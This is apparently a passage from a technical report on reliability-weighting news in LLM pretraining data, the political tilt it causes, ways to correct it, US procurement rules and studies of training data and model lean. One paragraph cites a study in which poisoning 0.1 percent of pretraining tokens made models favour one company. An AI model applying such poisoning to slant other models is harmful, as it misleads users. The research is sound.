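A curator who has measured the political shift can leave it alone, shrink it or remove it. Removing it usually lowers average reliability or repeats the same few outlets more often. The size of the correction depends on what the curator means by balance.

### What balance could mean

The simplest target is equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it doesn't determine how to treat centrist and unlabelled outlets. About two thirds of NewsGuard's sources have no political label.

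A curator could instead match the balance of partisan text to the public's political lean. If 30 percent of a country's adults place themselves on the left and 35 percent on the right (invented figures), left-leaning outlets would supply 30/65, or 46 percent, of the partisan text. This target requires choosing a country and a year. People use the same English-language model in Texas, Scotland and Kenya, where "left" and "right" mean different things.

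After applying reliability weights, a curator can adjust them so that each political side has the same share of text as it had in the original crawl. The curator then doesn't have to decide what the political mix should be. But the side that publishes more text gets more weight, and anyone with a few hundred automated sites can increase a side's share.

The hardest target to meet is fair coverage of the positions on each issue. If left-leaning outlets write mostly about climate and right-leaning ones mostly about immigration, the training data can contain equal amounts from each side while 90 percent of its climate coverage comes from the left and 90 percent of its immigration coverage comes from the right. Outlet labels can't fix this, partly because outlets on the same side disagree (conservatives disagree about tariffs, for example). The curator has to sort articles by issue and position,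 and decide which disputes are about values and which have a factual answer, because fair coverage of a vaccine's safety record doesn't require equal space for a false claim about it.

The first three targets all come down to a single number. If $L$ and $R$ are the weighted tokens on each side after reliability weighting, and $\tau$ is the target for the left share, the curator multiplies every right-leaning weight by

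$$\lambda = \frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{R}$$

In the invented 100-million-token corpus used earlier to compare weight functions, a reliability floor of 60 leaves 44 million left-leaning tokens and 26 million right-leaning ones. Giving the two sides equal amounts of text requires $\lambda = 1.69$, and matching the partisan lean of the invented public requires $\lambda = 1.97$.

### Why a common floor and equal pass rates conflict

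Two ideas of fairness pull against each other here. One is to hold every outlet to the same standard, and the other is to admit the same share of each side's text. Let $A_L(c)$ be the share of left-leaning text that scores at least $c$, and $A_R(c)$ the same for right-leaning text. A common floor $c$ gives equal pass rates only if

$$A_L(c) = A_R(c)$$

If left-leaning text scores higher across the whole range, no useful reliability floor can keep left- and right-leaning text balanced. In the invented corpus, 30 million left-leaning tokens score 90, 14 million score 70 and 6 million score 40. The right-leaning counts at those scores are 12, 14 and 24 million.

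| Floor | Left-leaning text that passes | Right-leaning text that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 88% | 52% |
| 80 | 60% | 24% |

A floor treats the two sides equally only if it admits everything or, when set above 90, admits nothing. In a real corpus, the two curves might cross at some score, and a floor set exactly there would happen to satisfy both ideas.

If raters have a partisan bias, outlets with the same score can differ in true reliability. In the model used earlier to test for bias, a left-leaning outlet's score is too high by $\beta/2$ and a right-leaning outlet's is too low by the same amount. When $\beta$ is 18, a curator who wants every outlet to have a true reliability of at least 60 needs a minimum score of 69 for left-leaning outlets and 51 for right-leaning ones.

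In the invented corpus, those two floors admit the same text as a single floor of 60, because no left-leaning text scores between 60 and 69 and no right-leaning text scores between 51 and 60. The left share stays at 62.9 percent even though the correction equalizes the two sides' average reliability. The right's scores are more spread out, with more text at the bottom, so fewer of its tokens meet the floor. A curator who wants equal pass rates therefore can't rely on removing bias from the scores.

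Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, faced the same conflict when they tried to push unreliable sites down in search results. Among their 3,211 labelled news domains, the unreliable ones with a lean label were overwhelmingly on the extreme right. They warn that fairness and safety may work against each other, and propose penalising sites only for things within their control, such as benefiting from link schemes (networks of sites that exist to inflate other sites' rankings). In a link graph of 93.9 million domains, removing the link schemes cut unreliable sites' scores on a standard measure of prominence by 10 percent and reliable sites' scores by 2 percent. The team identified link schemes by their tendency to link to sites already labelled unreliable, so any bias in those labels could still affect the result,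 even though penalising conduct sounds politically neutral.

### Corrections applied to the invented corpus

A **floor of 60 with no correction** is the starting point from the earlier comparison of weight functions. It gives a mean score of 82.0 and a left share of 62.9 percent.

The curator excludes text that scores below 60, then multiplies every remaining right-leaning weight by 1.69 so that left-leaning and right-leaning text have equal shares. The remaining left-leaning text averages 83.6 and the right-leaning text 79.2, so the mean with equal shares is 81.4. This removes the whole tilt and lowers the mean score by 0.6 points.

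The main drawback of equal shares is repetition. If training draws 400 million tokens, it goes through the left-leaning text 4.5 times and the right-leaning text 7.7 times, which exceeds the maximum of seven in *Olmo 3*. Capping the right-leaning text at seven passes yields 182 million tokens and leaves the left share at 54.5 percent. Equal shares also don't prevent one outlet from dominating a side. If a single newspaper supplies all the right-leaning text that scores 90, it still makes up 46 percent of that side's text.

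This correction keeps the highest-scoring 70 percent of each side's tokens, with no minimum score, which leaves 35 million per side. The left's share is 30 million tokens that score 90 and 5 million that score 70, averaging 87.1. The right's share is all 12 million that score 90, all 14 million that score 70 and 9 million that score 40, averaging 69.1. The overall mean is 78.1.

Compared with the plain floor, this rule replaces 9 million left-leaning tokens that score 70 with 9 million right-leaning tokens that score 40, which lowers the mean score by 9 × 30 / 70, or 3.9 points. No text needs to be repeated, but the curator would have to explain to a left-leaning newspaper that scores 70 why it was dropped for a site that scores 40.

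Adding 18 points to every right-leaning score makes the two sides' average scores equal. Right-leaning scores of 90, 70 and 40 become 108, 88 and 58. With weights proportional to these scores, the right's weighted total is 12 × 1.08 + 14 × 0.88 + 24 × 0.58 = 39.2 million, the same as the left's.

The added points raise the weights of the lowest-scoring sites by the largest percentage. A right-leaning site that scores 40 gains 45 percent, and one that scores 90 gains 20 percent. Text that scores 40 rises from 12.0 of 69.4 million weighted tokens (17.3 percent) to 16.3 of 78.4 million (20.8 percent), and the mean score falls from 75.7 to 73.9.

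Multiplying all right-leaning weights by the same number does less damage than adding points to the scores. With ordinary proportional weights, the left's weights total 39.2 million and the right's total 30.2 million, so the multiplier is 1.30. This makes the shares equal, with a mean score of 74.8 and 19.0 percent of the mix coming from text that scores 40. Adding points makes sense if the curator believes the scores are biased, but multiplying is better if the only goal is balance.

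| Rule | Mean score | Left share | Share of text that scores 40 | Effective sample (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 60 | 82.0 | 62.9% | 0% | 70 |
| Floor of 60, then equal shares | 81.4 | 50.0% | 0% | 65 |
| Top 70 percent of each side | 78.1 | 50.0% | 12.9% | 70 |
| Proportional | 75.7 | 56.5% | 17.3% | 92 |
| Proportional, then equal shares | 74.8 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 92 |
| Proportional with 18 points added | 73.9 | 50.0% | 20.8% | 95 |

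Adding points works especially badly when combined with a floor. With 18 extra points, the right-leaning sites that score 40 reach 58 and are still excluded, so the correction changes nothing. With 20 extra points, they reach 60, and 24 million tokens are added at once. The left share then drops from 62.9 to 46.8 percent, and the mean score drops from 82.0 to 71.3.

### The cost of getting the diagnosis wrong

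The mean scores above are only as fair as the ratings. Two extreme cases, both with proportional weights, show what is at stake.

If the whole 18-point gap reflects a real difference in reliability, adding 18 points to the right-leaning scores is a mistake. It balances the corpus but lowers its true average reliability by 1.8 points and raises its share of low-reliability text by 3.5 percentage points.

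If the whole gap is rater bias, leaving it uncorrected is a mistake. Suppose left-leaning outlets score 9 points too high and right-leaning ones 9 points too low. Weighting by true reliability gives the two groups equal shares and an average true reliability of 74.5. Weighting by the biased scores raises the left share to 56.5 percent without improving that average.

Which mistake is worse depends on the use. A model that answers medical questions can probably live with some political tilt more easily than with extra hoaxes, while one that summarises policy debates needs the range of arguments. If $p$ is the probability that the gap is bias, $T$ the harm from leaving a biased gap and $U$ the harm from correcting a real one, the correction is worthwhile when $pT > (1-p)U$, which means when

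$$p > \frac{U}{T+U}$$

A curator who thinks that wrongly admitting unreliable text is three times as bad as wrongly tilting the corpus should adjust the scores only if bias is more than 75 percent likely. The studies with politically balanced judges suggest that at least part of the American gap is real, so a full correction is hard to justify at that threshold, though a partial one could still be justified. Adding 9 points instead of 18 gives a left share of 53.0 percent and a mean of 74.8.

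| What the evidence suggests | What to do | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rater bias | Repair the scores by the estimated bias, or switch to a rating with narrower criteria, then apply one floor to everyone | Unreliable right-leaning sites get in or gain weight |
| Mostly misinformation asymmetry | Keep the scores and one floor. Equalise the shares above the floor if balance is a goal in itself | Accurate right-leaning sites with unfairly low scores stay out, and their arguments with them |
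| Unknown | Keep one moderate floor, equalise the shares above it up to a limit on repeats, and review by hand the large outlets just below the floor | Some of both, but less than from a full correction or none |

Setting the same minimum reliability score for all sources, then equalising the shares of left- and right-leaning text above it, is a good default because it works tolerably whatever causes the weights to track lean. It does not restore the range of opinion lost with the sources below that minimum. The right-leaning text that remains may come mostly from establishment conservative newspapers, with little from the populist sites that many conservatives read.

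The table assumes that any bias runs against the right. If raters have instead been lenient towards the right, correcting their scores would increase the tilt. Correcting for bias includes making that change, even when it is politically inconvenient.

### Alternatives to adjusting scores

**Checking articles.** An outlet's score only roughly predicts the reliability of each of its articles. Suppose 10 percent of the text on sites that score 40 is false or seriously misleading, on both the left and the right. An automated checker catches 80 percent of the bad text and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the rest. These rates are invented. Of the right's 24 million low-scoring tokens, the checker keeps 19.4 million good ones and 0.5 million bad ones. Of the left's 6 million, it keeps 4.9 million good ones and 0.1 million bad ones. Adding these to the text above the floor gives 49.0 million left-leaning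 tokens and 45.9 million right-leaning ones, a left share of 51.6 percent. This removes most of the tilt without adjusting for politics, and only 2.4 percent of the added text is bad.

The result depends on the checker being equally accurate on both sides. A checker that penalizes conservative phrasing would reintroduce rater bias article by article, where it is harder to see. Checkers are also better at catching false statements than at detecting omissions. The approach is most practical for a few large outlets just below the floor, where people can review a sample of the checker's decisions from each side.

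**Ratings by balanced lay panels** answer the objection that professionals from only one side decide which outlets are reliable, and they would help some large conservative outlets such as Fox News. But lay raters distrust unfamiliar sites, so the method works for a few dozen famous outlets and not for thousands of small ones. People would also have a reason to manipulate ratings that decide which outlets get into a training corpus. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, note that nobody had yet shown that crowdsourced ratings can withstand manipulation.

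**Audience diversity.** Bhadani and colleagues propose a signal that needs no one's opinion of the outlet, which is how politically mixed its readers are. They had web-browsing records from 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). For a site with $N$ visitors whose positions are $x_j$ and average $\bar x$, diversity is the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - \bar x)^2$$

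A site read only by strong Republicans has a variance of 0 and, oddly, so does a site read only by pure independents. A site read equally by strong Democrats and strong Republicans has the maximum variance of 9.

The average also limits the variance, which can't exceed $(7-\bar x)(\bar x-1)$. For example, an audience that averages 6 can't have a variance above 5. The researchers therefore held the average constant when they compared diversity with NewsGuard's scores. The correlation was 0.38 when each visitor counted once and 0.22 when each page view counted. Popularity was almost uncorrelated with reliability, at 0.03 and 0.05.

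A correlation of 0.38 is respectable but explains only about 14 percent of the remaining variation in scores. It also depends on how diversity is measured. Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues compared several definitions in *Political audience diversity and news quality*, an earlier, shorter version of the work. When they counted page views, variance still had a modest correlation with reliability (0.14), but the other measures had almost none.

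Audience diversity predicts NewsGuard scores much better for right-leaning sites than for left-leaning ones. Among sites with mostly Republican visitors, a variance in audience partisanship one standard deviation higher went with a score 13.1 points higher. Among sites with mostly Democratic visitors, the difference was 2.8 points, and it was too small to distinguish from zero when measured with page views. A curator could therefore use audience diversity to choose among unrated right-leaning sites.

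Audience diversity has serious drawbacks as a replacement for ratings. The least reliable sites clustered among those with the most Republican audiences, so requiring a minimum level of diversity would probably shift the corpus left as well. It would also penalise a careful partisan magazine for having loyal readers. The only evidence that the measure is valid is its agreement with NewsGuard, so it can't be used to test whether NewsGuard is fair. Most people who build corpora also lack the audience data that social media platforms have.

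A curator can separate reporting from opinion, applying the reliability weights to factual reporting, where reliability matters most, and seeking political balance in opinion pieces, where balance matters most.

Suppose a fifth of the text in every group of the invented corpus is political opinion. If the floor of 60 applies only to the other four fifths, 35.2 million left-leaning and 20.8 million right-leaning tokens of reporting remain, along with all the opinion, 10 million tokens from each side. The overall left share is 59.5 percent, but the opinion, where a model presumably picks up most of its political arguments, is evenly split. The drawback is that the corpus keeps 6 million tokens of opinion from outlets that score 40. Opinion pieces contain factual claims too, so a lower floor or an article check still makes sense for them.

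This needs software that can tell the two kinds of text apart. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, released classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and 24 formats, including news articles. They trained these small models to imitate a very large language model's labels on example pages. On pages where the large model was confident, the small ones agreed with it 93.5 percent of the time on topic and 91.8 percent on format, though agreement fell to 80.5 percent for the hardest format.

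No format corresponds to opinion. Editorials belong to "Nonfiction Writing", together with long reads, obituaries and memoirs, and an individual's opinions may count as a "Personal Blog". A curator would need to train another classifier for political opinion, and the same method of imitating a large model should work. The main classifiers also use each page's web address, from which an opinion classifier might learn that everything on a partisan site is opinion. The version without addresses is probably safer for this purpose, though slightly less accurate.

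Wettig and colleagues also provide some evidence that fixed shares needn't hurt a model. They decided how many tokens to take from each topic and format, then took the best-scoring pages within each group, as the "top 70 percent of each side" rule does. Models with one billion parameters averaged 51.6 percent on nine tests without a quality filter, 54.2 with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and 56.2 with the filter and fixed shares. However, they chose the shares to do well on two of those tests. Shares set for political balance wouldn't be chosen to raise test scores, so they might lower performance somewhat or not at all.

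### Whether to correct at all

The first argument against correcting for lean is that the developer has to decide where the political centre is and defend that choice to people who place it elsewhere. Every correction in the table requires someone to label outlets as left or right, whereas a reliability floor does not.

Corrections can also protect outlets that become less reliable. If every right-leaning outlet became 20 points less reliable, the "top 70 percent of each side" rule would still admit the same 35 million tokens, whereas a common floor would exclude any outlet that fell below it. And if the score gap reflects a real difference in reliability, so does a tilt in the selected text, just as a list of accurate medical sites might include few run by homeopaths.

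Correcting the weights may also do little to change a model's politics, because news is a small part of most web corpora and other text or later training may matter more. A developer might do better to measure the finished model's lean before correcting anything.

However, a model learns more from its training corpus than facts, including how people argue for lower taxes or stronger unions. A site's failure to name its owner is not evidence of how good its arguments are, and criteria like ownership disclosure may account for some of the score gap. The homeopathy comparison also doesn't apply to questions of value, because a record of accuracy can't show which side is right.

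A developer who knows about the shift and leaves it alone is also making a political choice. That choice is difficult to defend as necessary for accuracy, because equalising shares above the floor removes the shift and lowers the average score by 0.6 points.

The arguments about rewarding unreliable outlets apply strongly to lowering the reliability floor for one side, but only weakly to rebalancing text that has already passed a common floor. Rebalancing therefore seems reasonable even without evidence of bias, as long as the curator watches for repetition. Lowering the floor for one side needs good evidence that the ratings are unfair to it. The objection about who decides the labels applies to both corrections.

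### What US procurement rules ask of developers

Developers who sell to the American government also have to consider its rules on political neutrality. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
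- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order applies to federal purchases but not private sales. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing, for example, a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

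In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies buy things, turned the order into instructions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask what the developer did in training that affects factuality, and for the results of its bias tests, but they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

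Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions source ratings, so how they apply to reliability weighting is open to interpretation. A reliability floor fits the truth-seeking principle well. How the neutrality principle applies depends largely on the word "intentionally". A curator who applies a floor without a political aim can say that the resulting partisan tilt is a side effect. A correction for lean deliberately uses political labels, though its purpose is neutrality. Critics of the result could challenge either method, and the best defence for both is a written record of the reasons.

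For a few months, a draft rule came much closer to regulating the corpus itself. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a contract clause in June 2026. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes its ban on intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments through methods including "training data selection".

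GSA's draft rule banned partisan judgments, not data selection as such. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, therefore overstated the rule's reach when it objected in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that virtually every model would break it, since every developer has to select training data. ACT's point about models with openly released weights was stronger. A contractor who builds on one can't audit how someone else chose the training text, and so can't certify that the choice was neutral. Civil-liberties groups also asked GSA to drop the requirements, and one of them, EPIC (2026), called the requirements ill-defined.

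GSA largely backed down in the clause it issued on September 28, 2026, which replaced the neutrality rules with one duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause also drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in outputs, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must also hand over documents related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists the principles. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports mostly relieved reactions.

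The Defense Department has kept closer to the original language. It issued its guidance in October 2026, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, compliance with the order and the OMB memorandum is mandatory, and contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may violate the principles. Officials can adjust the contract language to the risk of each purchase.

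As of early December 2026, the executive order remains in force. The OMB memorandum will expire on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA's clause has applied to the agency's new solicitations since October 19, and formal rulemaking and another round of public comment are still to come. A developer that sells to several agencies may therefore face different wording in each contract.

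### What to record

An outsider should be able to use the curator's record to see what the curator did, repeat the calculation and work out the result of a different choice. The table shows such a record for the invented corpus, with a floor of 60 and equal shares.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | Name of the rater, date of the snapshot, and whether the curator used the total score or single criteria |
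| Coverage | 100% of news tokens rated (in a real corpus, also the rule for unrated sites) |
| Lean labels | Source and date, and the share of tokens without a label |
| Meaning of balance | Equal text from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets |
| Rule | Floor of 60, then right-leaning weights multiplied by 1.69 |
| Left share | 50.0% at first, 62.9% after the floor, 50.0% after the correction |
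| Mean score | 69.4 at first, 82.0 after the floor, 81.4 after the correction |
| Text excluded | 6 million left-leaning tokens and 24 million right-leaning ones |
| Average passes, if training draws 400 million tokens | 4.5 for left-leaning text, 7.7 for right-leaning text |
| Reason | Cause of the score gap unknown, and the correction admits nothing below the floor |

The figures before the correction matter as much as the final ones. A reader who sees only a left share of 50 percent can't tell that the floor removed four times as much right-leaning text as left-leaning text. Token counts by topic and format, before and after each step, would also show whether the floor changed the amount of political text. The classifiers from Wettig and colleagues can produce these counts.

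The curator should write down the target and the reason for it before calculating any shares. Someone who tries several rules and keeps the one whose result they like best can always find a principle to justify it. The record should also include any disagreements among the people who chose the rule, and a date for reviewing the decision when the ratings change.

Ideally the developer also publishes the list of outlets and their weights. If the rating's licence forbids this, it can publish token totals by score band and lean, along with the code and the snapshot date, so an auditor with their own subscription to the ratings can rebuild the list.

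## Checking what the weighting did to the trained model

A curator can calculate how a set of weights changes the mix of sources, but the calculation doesn't show whether a model trained on that mix gives different answers. No published experiment appears to have varied only the reliability weighting and then measured both the model's accuracy and its political lean. The closest evidence comes from comparing models with their training text and from training models on deliberately slanted text.

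### Political content in the training text

Sampling weights affect pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning follows, using much smaller sets of example answers and human preferences. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the data used in both stages for the open models Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia.

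They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, mostly by random sampling, and left out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" includes all documents without political content, which make up most of the web.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
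|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

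The real imbalance may be larger, because when the classifier was tested on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

An appendix to the study counts documents by news outlet instead. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent, so 85 percent of the text from these outlets came from left-leaning ones. The left-leaning share was 86 percent for RefinedWeb and 80 percent for Dolmino 3. These percentages depend heavily on the list of outlets, 94 of the most visited American news sites in 2019. The team labelled 74 of them (79 percent) left-leaning, so a corpus with equal amounts of text from every outlet would also look very left-leaning.

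The outlet counts are more useful for estimating how much a reliability floor could change the ratio. Suppose a floor removed every document from the 20 right-leaning outlets, and the classifier had labelled all of those documents right-leaning. The ratio in Dolma 3 would rise from 1.77 to 3.84 / (2.17 − 0.20), or 1.95. A real floor would also remove small sites not on the list, but most political text in a web corpus comes from sources other than well-known news outlets.

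### Why a correlation of 0.88 is weak evidence

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the text with the positions of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the dataset is

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They worded each statement in 72 ways, because a model's answer can change with the wording, and collected 30 answers to each version.

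The models' stances correlated with those in their data at 0.88 on average. The highest correlation was 0.96, for Olmo 3 after fine-tuning on example answers, and the lowest was 0.66, for Pythia. Pythia often gave no usable answer, and its correlation was not statistically significant.

The average correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence that models absorb the politics of their training text than it sounds, because there are only eight issues and five of the seven comparisons involve versions of Olmo 3. The correlation is also high largely because both the text and the models lean left. The left-wing position is to support the policy on four of the issues and to oppose it on the other four. Based on the published counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon2, which was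 trained on RefinedWeb.

A correlation also ignores the size of the stances, so it would stay the same if every stance of a model became twice as strong. A curator therefore can't use the result to predict how far a model would move if the left share of its news rose from 50 to 63 percent. The Pile had the highest proportion of left-leaning documents of the pretraining corpora, but Pythia, the model trained on it, had the least consistent left lean. Pythia was the only one of the three models that slightly favoured restricting migration.

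Ceron and colleagues state that they have not shown cause and effect. They leave it to future work to change the training data and measure the effect on both stance and factuality. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), a study of which news sources models prefer, gives another reason for caution. It counted how often documents in pretraining corpora mention each source together with the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts did not match the models' preferences.

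The four pretraining corpora had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, although their developers had filtered them differently. The strength of those stances differed on some issues, including foreign policy and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation has only a limited effect on the overall political direction of a corpus. But the usual filters remove spam and badly written pages. A filter that removes outlets by reliability score could have a larger effect, because the scores are correlated with partisan lean.

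### Experiments that changed the text

The classic experiment is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). Feng, Park and colleagues continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

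Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. Most of the shifts were small. News moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points on social questions and 0.61 on economic ones. Reddit had a larger effect, and its left-leaning forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Each of these corpora came entirely from one part of the political spectrum. Reliability weighting only changes the proportions of different sources in the training data, so its effect should be even smaller.

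Feng and colleagues also trained the RoBERTa models to recognise misinformation, using PolitiFact's verdicts. The original model scored 88.8 percent. Further pretraining on left-leaning news made almost no difference (88.6 percent), while right-leaning news lowered the score to 86.5 percent. That could mean that the model learned less about accuracy from the right-leaning text, or that PolitiFact's judgements are closer to those of left-leaning outlets. The results by outlet also showed a problem that a single accuracy score would have missed, which is that each model was stricter with misinformation from the other side's media than with its own side's.

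The closest recent experiment concerns state propaganda. In *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe further pretraining of Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
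- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

The researchers then fine-tuned each model in the usual way, in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time when compared with the original model, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

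Matching by topic and date makes this good evidence that a model picks up the slant of a source and not just the subjects it covers. However, Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so a small addition could have a large effect. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest in languages that are scarce in the training data. English-language news is plentiful, so adjusting its weights would probably have much less effect.

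The study also found that about 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Only 12 percent of those documents were on known government or news sites, so rating by domain from a list of such sites would miss most of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents a multilingual European model, reports that the model's developers blocked domains on public and custom lists of disinformation sources. They also filtered Russian text by topic, because Russian law suppresses some views on subjects such as LGBT rights.

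Filtering out state media removes a far larger share of the data in some languages than in others. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur.

### Training for truth and political lean

Training a model to be more truthful could also move it left, even if the political mix of its sources stays the same. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which score text to guide fine-tuning.

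The team trained Pythia models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, separately on each of four datasets, which included science questions and basic facts about the world. The resulting 12 models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Eleven of the models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the difference usually grew with model size.

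Political content in the truthfulness data doesn't explain the result. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style. A very simple model that uses just short word sequences reproduced the pattern for only one of the four datasets.

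Pythia's pretraining may explain part of the trained model's left lean. Most of the political text in the Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset, leans left, so Pythia may already have associated left-leaning wording with text that reads as factual. Training on true statements could then have strengthened that association. Testing this would require repeating the training on models pretrained on politically balanced text.

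The lean varied by topic. It was strongest on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Most of the statements are opinions, and another language model wrote them, so a high score doesn't mean a statement is true.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that the usual aims of fine-tuning, making a model helpful, honest and harmless, overlap with left-leaning principles. If so, even a perfectly balanced corpus could produce a left-leaning chatbot. But this argument is about values, so it doesn't readily explain why training on science questions would change how a reward model scores statements about unions.

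For a curator, the risk is in attributing a finished model's lean to the source weights when it came from later training.

### How fine-tuning can hide or swamp the effect

Fine-tuning can reduce a difference between two models without removing its cause. Suppose a model has stance $m$ after pretraining, fine-tuning pulls it towards stance $t$, and it keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its original position. Its final stance is

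$$m' = \rho\,m + (1-\rho)\,t$$

If two models go through the same fine-tuning, the difference between them shrinks to $\rho$ times its original size. Fine-tuning also moves both models towards $t$, and this shift can easily be larger than the remaining difference. For Olmo 3, the shift is probably to the left, since its fine-tuning data leans left.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how small $\rho$ can be. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens favoured one company over a rival, models preferred that company about 19 percentage points more often than models trained on clean text. After fine-tuning, the effect was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion, so the larger model kept about 14 percent of the effect it had before fine-tuning. At that rate,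 a 10-point difference between a weighted and an unweighted model would shrink to 1.4 points.

The effect doesn't always fade. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, the pro-government slant was still obvious after fine-tuning, perhaps because the fine-tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese. A lean that seems gone may still show up in another language, or after another developer fine-tunes the same model differently.

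Different fine-tuning methods can also give the same pretrained model different biases. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) compared two models that different developers had fine-tuned from the same version of Llama. They asked each model to judge claims from social media accounts whose owners had different jobs. One developer's fine-tuning had made the model more likely to doubt people with lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point, and the other's had not.

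### An experiment that separates reliability from lean

The missing experiment needs four models that differ only in how researchers select the news in the pretraining text. The table uses the invented 100-million-token corpus from the earlier calculations, with a reliability floor of 60.

| Model | Mean score | Left share | Different news text (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 69.4 | 50.0% | 100 |
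| Weighted | 82.0 | 62.9% | 70 |
| Weighted and balanced | 81.4 | 50.0% | 70 |
| Random removal | 69.4 | 50.0% | 70 |

For the random removal, the researchers delete 30 percent of the text from each combination of score and lean, which leaves the averages unchanged. Without a model trained on the remaining text, they could mistake the effect of having less text for an effect of reliability.

Three comparisons then answer three questions:

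1. **Does reliability help?** The balanced model and the random-removal model have the same left share, but their sources differ by 12 points in mean score. If the balanced model isn't more accurate, the weighting has achieved little.
2. **Does the political shift reach the answers?** The weighted model and the balanced one have almost the same mean score but different left shares. If their stances match, the correction for lean was unnecessary for this model.
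3. **How much does losing text matter?** The unweighted and random-removal models differ only in how much news text they have and how often they repeat it.

The balanced model repeats its right-leaning text more often than its left-leaning text, which could affect the second comparison. A larger supply of highly rated right-leaning text would reduce the problem.

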